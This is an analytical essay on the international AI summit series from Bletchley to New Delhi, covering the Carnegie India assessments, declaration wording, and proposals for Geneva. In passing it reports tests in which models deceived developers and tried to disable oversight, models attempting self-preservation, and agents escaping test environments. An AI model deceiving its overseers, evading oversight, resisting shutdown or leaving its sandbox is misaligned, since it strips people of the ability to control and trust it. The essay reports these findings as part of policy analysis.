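Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced that the institute's name would change from "safety" to "security". According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a team on criminal misuse, but Kyle said that its work "won't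 change". Ten days later he told Parliament that risks might also come "from the models themselves", according to Parallel Parliament (2025), so the institute had not abandoned the question of losing control of AI.

The American change went further, though both countries kept testing models. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new Center for AI Standards and Innovation would still test models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, through voluntary agreements with developers. The statement does not list loss of control among these risks. The center would also assess the AI systems of America's adversaries and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology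 by foreign governments.

### Cuéllar, the critics and one supporter

In the 2026 interview, Singh asked Cuéllar whether Paris had diluted the safety agenda or made a necessary correction. Cuéllar chose to "split the difference" and called the turn "a predictable and reasonable direction". He reasoned that Bletchley had put AI on the world's agenda and Seoul had brought in the companies, so it was natural to ask next what the technology could do for health care, education or banking. He also thought that Europeans had tired of their reputation as regulators and wanted to be closer to the frontier. In *From Safety to Impact* (2026), Charukeshi Bhatt of Carnegie India is similarly untroubled and describes Paris as having broadened the agenda.

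Cuéllar's example of combining safety with benefits was ROOST, a project announced in Paris and funded by several philanthropies. It develops free, open-source safety tools for companies that cannot afford to build their own. Singh and Cuéllar do not discuss the example's limits, but ROOST deals mainly with harmful online content, such as child abuse images, and has little to do with the dangers that concerned delegates at Bletchley. Cuéllar's verdict is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the interview, in which he warned that the world was not taking loss of control seriously enough and pointed to early evidence of models that scheme. It was predictable that the summit would sideline this subject, but he does not really explain why that was reasonable.

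Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that the organisers had removed risk from the programme. Participants who wanted to present company safety frameworks or new security threats had to do so in hotels around Paris. Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which originated at the Bletchley summit, was discussed in a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh noticed that the speakers said little about present-day harms either, which suggests that the summit did not simply shift its focus from distant dangers to immediate ones. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* was harsher, accusing Macron of turning a safety summit into a showcase for French technology. It quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Csernatoni had warned the previous October that Paris might sideline safety.

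In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, published by Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy (2025) was delighted by the turn away from safety. He considers human extinction a far-fetched worry that distracts from real dangers, including amateurs making biological weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks. He thinks the United States and Britain missed an opportunity by not signing the Paris statement, because their signatures would have confirmed the change of direction. Yet the statement omits the dangers he considers real, apart from disinformation, as well as extinction. He was also too confident in dismissing loss of control in early 2025, when Singer had just reported tests in which Anthropic's Claude strategically deceived its developer in 12 percent of cases and OpenAI's o1 tried to switch off its oversight in 5 percent.

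MacCarthy and Ó hÉigeartaigh agree more than their tone suggests. Both want state-backed institutes to keep testing the most advanced models for security threats. Ó hÉigeartaigh even advised against trying to restore Bletchley's agenda at the next summit, because a separate, narrower process would have a better chance of American support.

### How France did against Pouget's conditions

France did little to show that its concern went beyond its own companies. The statement opposed market concentration, and a new partnership called Current AI was to support projects for the public good (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*). But Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Mistral featured prominently. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* reports that OpenAI executives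 said government leaders in private meetings cared more about attracting data centres than about safety. This may be why the French approach did not put those leaders off, since they wanted the same for their own countries.

France got about halfway to a positive plan for risk. The statement mentions the dangers Pouget had suggested, including concentrated power and threats to jobs and linguistic diversity, and the observatories at least give governments a way to study AI's effects on work and energy. But France offered no comparable plan for misuse or loss of control, and the statement does not explain why open development would handle those dangers better than security rules.

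France kept to its earlier agreements on paper, since the Paris statement praises Bletchley and Seoul and withdraws nothing. In practice, it let the work on thresholds lapse, and Britain, which had started the series, refused to sign. The American refusal is less clearly France's fault. Pouget wrote while Joe Biden was president and expected France to resist an America preoccupied with AI's dangers. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's main AI order within hours of taking office, so by February 2025 the United States had moved closer to France on risk but still objected to the statement. Britain and the United States both endorsed the Delhi Declaration a year later.

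## New Delhi: Carnegie India as organizer and assessor

Carnegie India spent ten months helping to prepare the New Delhi summit and then published a collection of essays judging it.

### Carnegie India before the summit

Preparation was under way by April 2025, when Carnegie India and India's Ministry of External Affairs hosted the Global Technology Summit. According to Carnegie India's *2025 Global Technology Summit* (2025), the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, gave the inaugural address and held a conversation with Chaudhuri. A panel the next day on India's coming AI summit included S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, France's ambassador for digital affairs, and a policy director from Meta India. According to the programme, India had called for "democratizing" AI, a phrase that became a section heading in the Delhi Declaration.

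The second event, on 11 December 2025, was an official part of the summit process. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025* (2025) describes it as a pre-summit event, again hosted with the foreign ministry. People who had built AI tools for farming, health care and education talked about how hard it was to expand them. Other sessions covered access to computing power and data quality.

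Chaudhuri used the occasion to argue for India's approach, telling the news agency ANI that discussions in the United States and China often revolve around superintelligence, whereas India cares about what AI can do now for farmers, patients and students. The headline of ANI's report in The Tribune, *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025), comes from the agency's paraphrase, and Chaudhuri's quoted remarks are milder. He called regulation "obviously important" and expected some of it, but thought the government did not want to regulate while the technology was still developing. His main example was a service that advises 16 million Indian farmers on their crops in 19 or 20 languages. Its reach is impressive but does not show whether the advice improved harvests.

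Carnegie India assessed a summit that it had helped to prepare. It hosted the December event and was a knowledge partner to the working group on economic growth and social good, contributing to the group's main product, the Global AI Impact Commons. Some contributors to the collection criticise Indian policy sharply, but its favourable claims about the summit need checking against the official texts.

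### Singh's case for development

The collection came out on 30 April 2026, ten weeks after the summit. In it, Singh argues that New Delhi established development as a proper aim of international cooperation on AI, no longer a topic to discuss only after safety questions were settled. Earlier summits had mostly dealt with how to build and govern frontier models safely, while India focused on how people in poorer countries could use existing models and who controls the computing power and data behind them. Singh also worries that badly designed rules could entrench the companies and countries that already lead, a fear that France's AI commission had raised before the Paris summit.

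This was a change of emphasis more than a new subject. The governments at Bletchley had welcomed "development-orientated approaches" to help poorer countries build up their AI capacity, and the Paris signatories put access to AI first among their priorities. But India built a whole summit around the idea, with three themes called sutras (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups called chakras. Singh expects this direction to be hard to reverse at Geneva. The Swiss title, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", does not indicate whether that summit will continue it.

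Singh's figures for the summit's success need some care. She reports attendance of 600,000, more than $200 billion in investment announcements, and an Indian target of 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, by the end of 2026. The attendance and investment figures come from Indian government press releases, which the PDF of the collection by Singh and colleagues links to. Ranjan's essay in the same collection reports that Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani Enterprises $100 billion by 2035. Together these two long-term pledges come to $210 billion, about as much as Singh's total.

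Singh regards the breadth of support for the Delhi Declaration as proof that a developing country can set the terms of a major technology negotiation. Getting the United States, China, Russia and the EU to endorse one text was an achievement. But the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and Bharadwaj reports that the American delegation said at the summit that it strongly disagreed with any mechanism for governing AI globally. The signatures are therefore stronger evidence that India is skilled at finding acceptable wording than that ninety countries share its priorities.

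The companies that signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments promised to publish data on how people use their systems so that governments and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to improve testing in neglected languages and cultures. Such testing matters because, as Bhatt explains, a model with little training in a language may answer fluently with reasoning drawn from elsewhere, and users who cannot check the answer may never notice. As Singh and Bharadwaj describe the commitments, though, neither promise defines when a model would be too dangerous to release. The Seoul commitments already covered that question, and several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed both sets of commitments.

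### The Global AI Impact Commons

The Commons is an online collection of AI projects that have already produced measurable benefits. Mittal and Singh think that developing countries often face similar problems, such as overstretched hospitals and fragile food supplies, but rarely learn systematically from one another's solutions. They also describe a "pilot purgatory", where many projects succeed in a trial but nobody expands them.

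Each entry uses a standard format to record the project's results, partners and measures of success, along with the money, staff and technology another country would need to copy it. Officials need these details to judge whether a project would suit their own country. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool for courtrooms in India. It needs few resources and works within a common-law system, so it may suit African countries that inherited similar courts, and some are now piloting it.

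Carnegie India contributed to the project, but Mittal and Singh still discuss what could go wrong. Somebody has to verify new submissions and keep old entries up to date, which requires a permanent institution and stable funding. They also want the Commons to include projects that missed their goals, harmed users or closed down.

That last suggestion matters more than they acknowledge. If ten hospitals try a diagnostic tool and it works in one, a collection of successes will include only that one. A health minister reading the entry could not tell that the odds were poor, or what the successful hospital did differently. Without failures, the Commons can show that something is possible but not how likely it is to work elsewhere, which a government needs to know before it spends public money.

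The other essays are about India's own policies. Ranjan warns that data centres could more than double their water use by 2030, to 358 billion litres a year, while India still has no binding rules to make them sustainable. Bhandari thinks India would gain more from becoming indispensable in parts of the chip supply chain, such as packaging and testing processors, than from trying to make everything itself. Bhatt argues that including more languages in AI has to start with paying and involving their speakers, well before anyone assembles a dataset.

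### How often the declarations mention safety

Bharadwaj tracks how the summits' focus on safety changed by counting references to it in their main declarations. He finds 15 in the declaration from Bletchley, 14 in the one from Seoul, 6 in the one from Paris and none in the one from New Delhi. He does not explain his counting rule, and the four texts differ in length.

The table below gives new counts for three of them, based on the official versions: the Bletchley text and the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), both published by the UK government, and the Indian foreign ministry's text. The safety count covers only the words "safe" and "safety" in the body of each declaration, so it leaves out titles, lists of signatories and longer words such as "safeguards". The last column counts "risk", "risks" and "risk-based".

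| Declaration | Bharadwaj's count | Recount | Approximate length | Safety words per 1,000 | Risk words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 15 | 1,135 words | 13 | 18 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 12 | 680 words | 18 | 4 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 915 words | 0 | 0 |

Bharadwaj's counts for Bletchley and New Delhi are correct. His count of 14 for Seoul is correct only if it includes the title and the word "safeguards", and also counting Bletchley's title would raise that total to 16. His 6 references for Paris would come to only 9 per 1,000 words even if that text were as short as Seoul's, so the drop there is real.

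Adjusting for length changes the result for Seoul, where the leaders used "safety" more often per word than at Bletchley. However, nine of their 12 uses are in the names of other documents and meetings or in variations on the slogan "safety, innovation and inclusivity". Their references to risk fell from 18 to 4, and they named no specific danger, whereas the Bletchley governments had worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and "catastrophic" harm. On this measure, the leaders' declarations began to focus less on danger about nine months before the Paris summit.

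The detail was in the next day's ministerial statement, which warned about biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. India signed that statement, though Bharadwaj's table omits it. Less than two years before hosting its own summit, India had therefore accepted much more explicit language about danger than the Delhi Declaration contains.

The table also gives nine countries for Seoul but lists ten, and Bharadwaj's essay leaves out South Korea, the co-host. His overcount for New Delhi is an easy mistake to make. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) made the same mistake, with a headline of 88 countries when the minister's figure was 86 countries and two organisations.

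Bharadwaj also reports that the working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared repository for testing and deploying AI in the Global South. The declaration's signatories instead recognised, under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", a "Trusted AI Commons" that would collect tools, benchmarks and good practices. This is probably the same project under a new name, since the descriptions are so similar, but neither Bharadwaj nor the governments confirm it.

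The fall from 15 uses of "safety" to none is unlikely to be an accident in a series that started as the AI Safety Summit. But the count doesn't show why the negotiators dropped the word, or whether governments did less about safety as a result. Britain and the United States also removed "safety" from the names of their institutes, but both institutes still test models for dangerous abilities.

The Delhi declaration does not support Bharadwaj's generous explanation that India broadened the earlier focus on safety to include security. The Bletchley text already included cybersecurity and biotechnology, while the Delhi signatories recognised the importance of security in a single sentence, without saying what AI needed to be secured against. If they had only replaced one word with the other, the same dangers would still appear in the declaration, but it does not mention weapons, cyberattacks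 or loss of control.

### Critics and Cuéllar's answer

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was less impressed than Carnegie India. It correctly observed that the declaration does not mention frontier AI, and it judged the companies' promises weaker than those made at Seoul. The comparison with Seoul is fair with respect to how companies handle severe risks, but the New Delhi promises mostly had another purpose.

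Commentary from the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, criticised corporate influence and the exclusion of civil society. Singh's attendance figures do not rebut this criticism, because visiting an exhibition is different from shaping a declaration. The declaration's wording partly supports the complaint. Governments at Bletchley and Seoul named civil society among the groups they wanted to work with. The Delhi signatories referred twice to a "multistakeholder" approach, but the only group they singled out was industry, when they recognised its voluntary measures. Fortune found mixed feelings among people who had hoped the summit would help middle powers shape AI and keep a few American and Chinese companies from collecting most of the benefits.

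In their interview, Singh asked Cuéllar whether the summit series was maturing or trying to be everything to everyone. Cuéllar placed himself in the middle. He argued that a global conversation about risk is impossible without taking seriously what different people stand to gain. Carnegie's episode notes summarise his view as "not a dilution of the AI safety agenda", a firmer phrase than any he used in the transcript.

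Cuéllar used fossil fuels to explain this. They brought cheap fertiliser and transport, but people living near factories suffered more from the pollution, and those who were already comfortable had less to gain. AI might similarly matter most to people who will never have enough good doctors nearby, even if it is not yet as good as every doctor. He thinks that once participants at a summit have acknowledged those needs, they can also discuss attacks on infrastructure, geopolitical tension and loss of human control.

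Cuéllar was also struck by who attended. Earlier summits had brought together senior decision-makers and a somewhat larger circle of experts. The New Delhi summit also drew students, young professionals and people starting companies, who wanted to know what AI would mean for their jobs and children. He had heard much the same questions from a European leader at Bletchley.

Cuéllar is right that wider participation need not weaken attention to safety, though Bletchley is better evidence for this than New Delhi. In 2023, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm and promised help for developing countries. This makes it harder to blame the omission of such risks from the New Delhi declaration on the inclusion of the Global South. American opposition to global governance is at least as plausible a reason, and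 India's wish to talk about benefits is another. Cuéllar's second step, in which the larger group turns to the risks, did not happen in the New Delhi declaration.

### Proposals for Geneva

Bharadwaj wants Switzerland to take up that second step in 2027. He sees little appetite for a global AI watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, especially among the leading AI powers. He suggests a more modest role for the Swiss hosts, which is to help countries agree on what "secure" and "trustworthy" mean in practice and how to build the capacity to meet those standards.

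Bharadwaj also proposes talks on a shared body that would audit AI models independently. It would be modelled on CERN, where many countries share equipment that few could afford alone. He argues that testing AI models is also expensive, so for now mainly big technology companies and state-backed institutes do it. A shared body could give developing countries and start-ups access to testing tools, and could test how models perform in local conditions.

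This is the most concrete proposal in the collection, but the comparison with CERN obscures the problem of access. CERN's scientists run their own machines, while auditors would need access to models that belong to companies. Unless a law required companies to grant it, the auditors would have to rely on the same voluntary cooperation as the British and American institutes. Bharadwaj does not say who would pay, or what would happen if a model failed. Still, a laboratory that publishes findings without power to enforce them might face less American resistance than a regulator would.

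Cuéllar would like Geneva to look more closely at how AI is changing families, companies and other organisations. He did not think this was necessarily a subject for summit agreements, but in the Singh and Cuéllar interview he hoped it would lead countries to cooperate on evaluation. They could share methods for detecting scheming, assessing the risk of losing control, and recognising when people and machines work well together. He also mentioned a "CERN for AI", an idea he credited to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, though he had in mind a scientific research body more than an auditor.

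Cuéllar explained what losing control would mean by comparing advanced AI to the corporation, another human creation that makes decisions no single person fully controls. Corporations have produced enormous wealth as well as environmental disasters, and societies still struggle to align them with the public good. His evidence that AI could pose a similar problem included controlled tests in which models had tried to preserve themselves. Since the interview, Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments, which makes his concern more pressing.

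Cuéllar told Singh that he worried more about AI moving too fast than about governments moving too slowly, but he did not want to slow its development. His position therefore depends heavily on better evaluation. His proposal would be easier to start than Bharadwaj's, because a few willing countries could exchange methods without waiting for ninety to agree. It could also give an international auditor a set of tests that its members trust, which the auditor would need from its first day.
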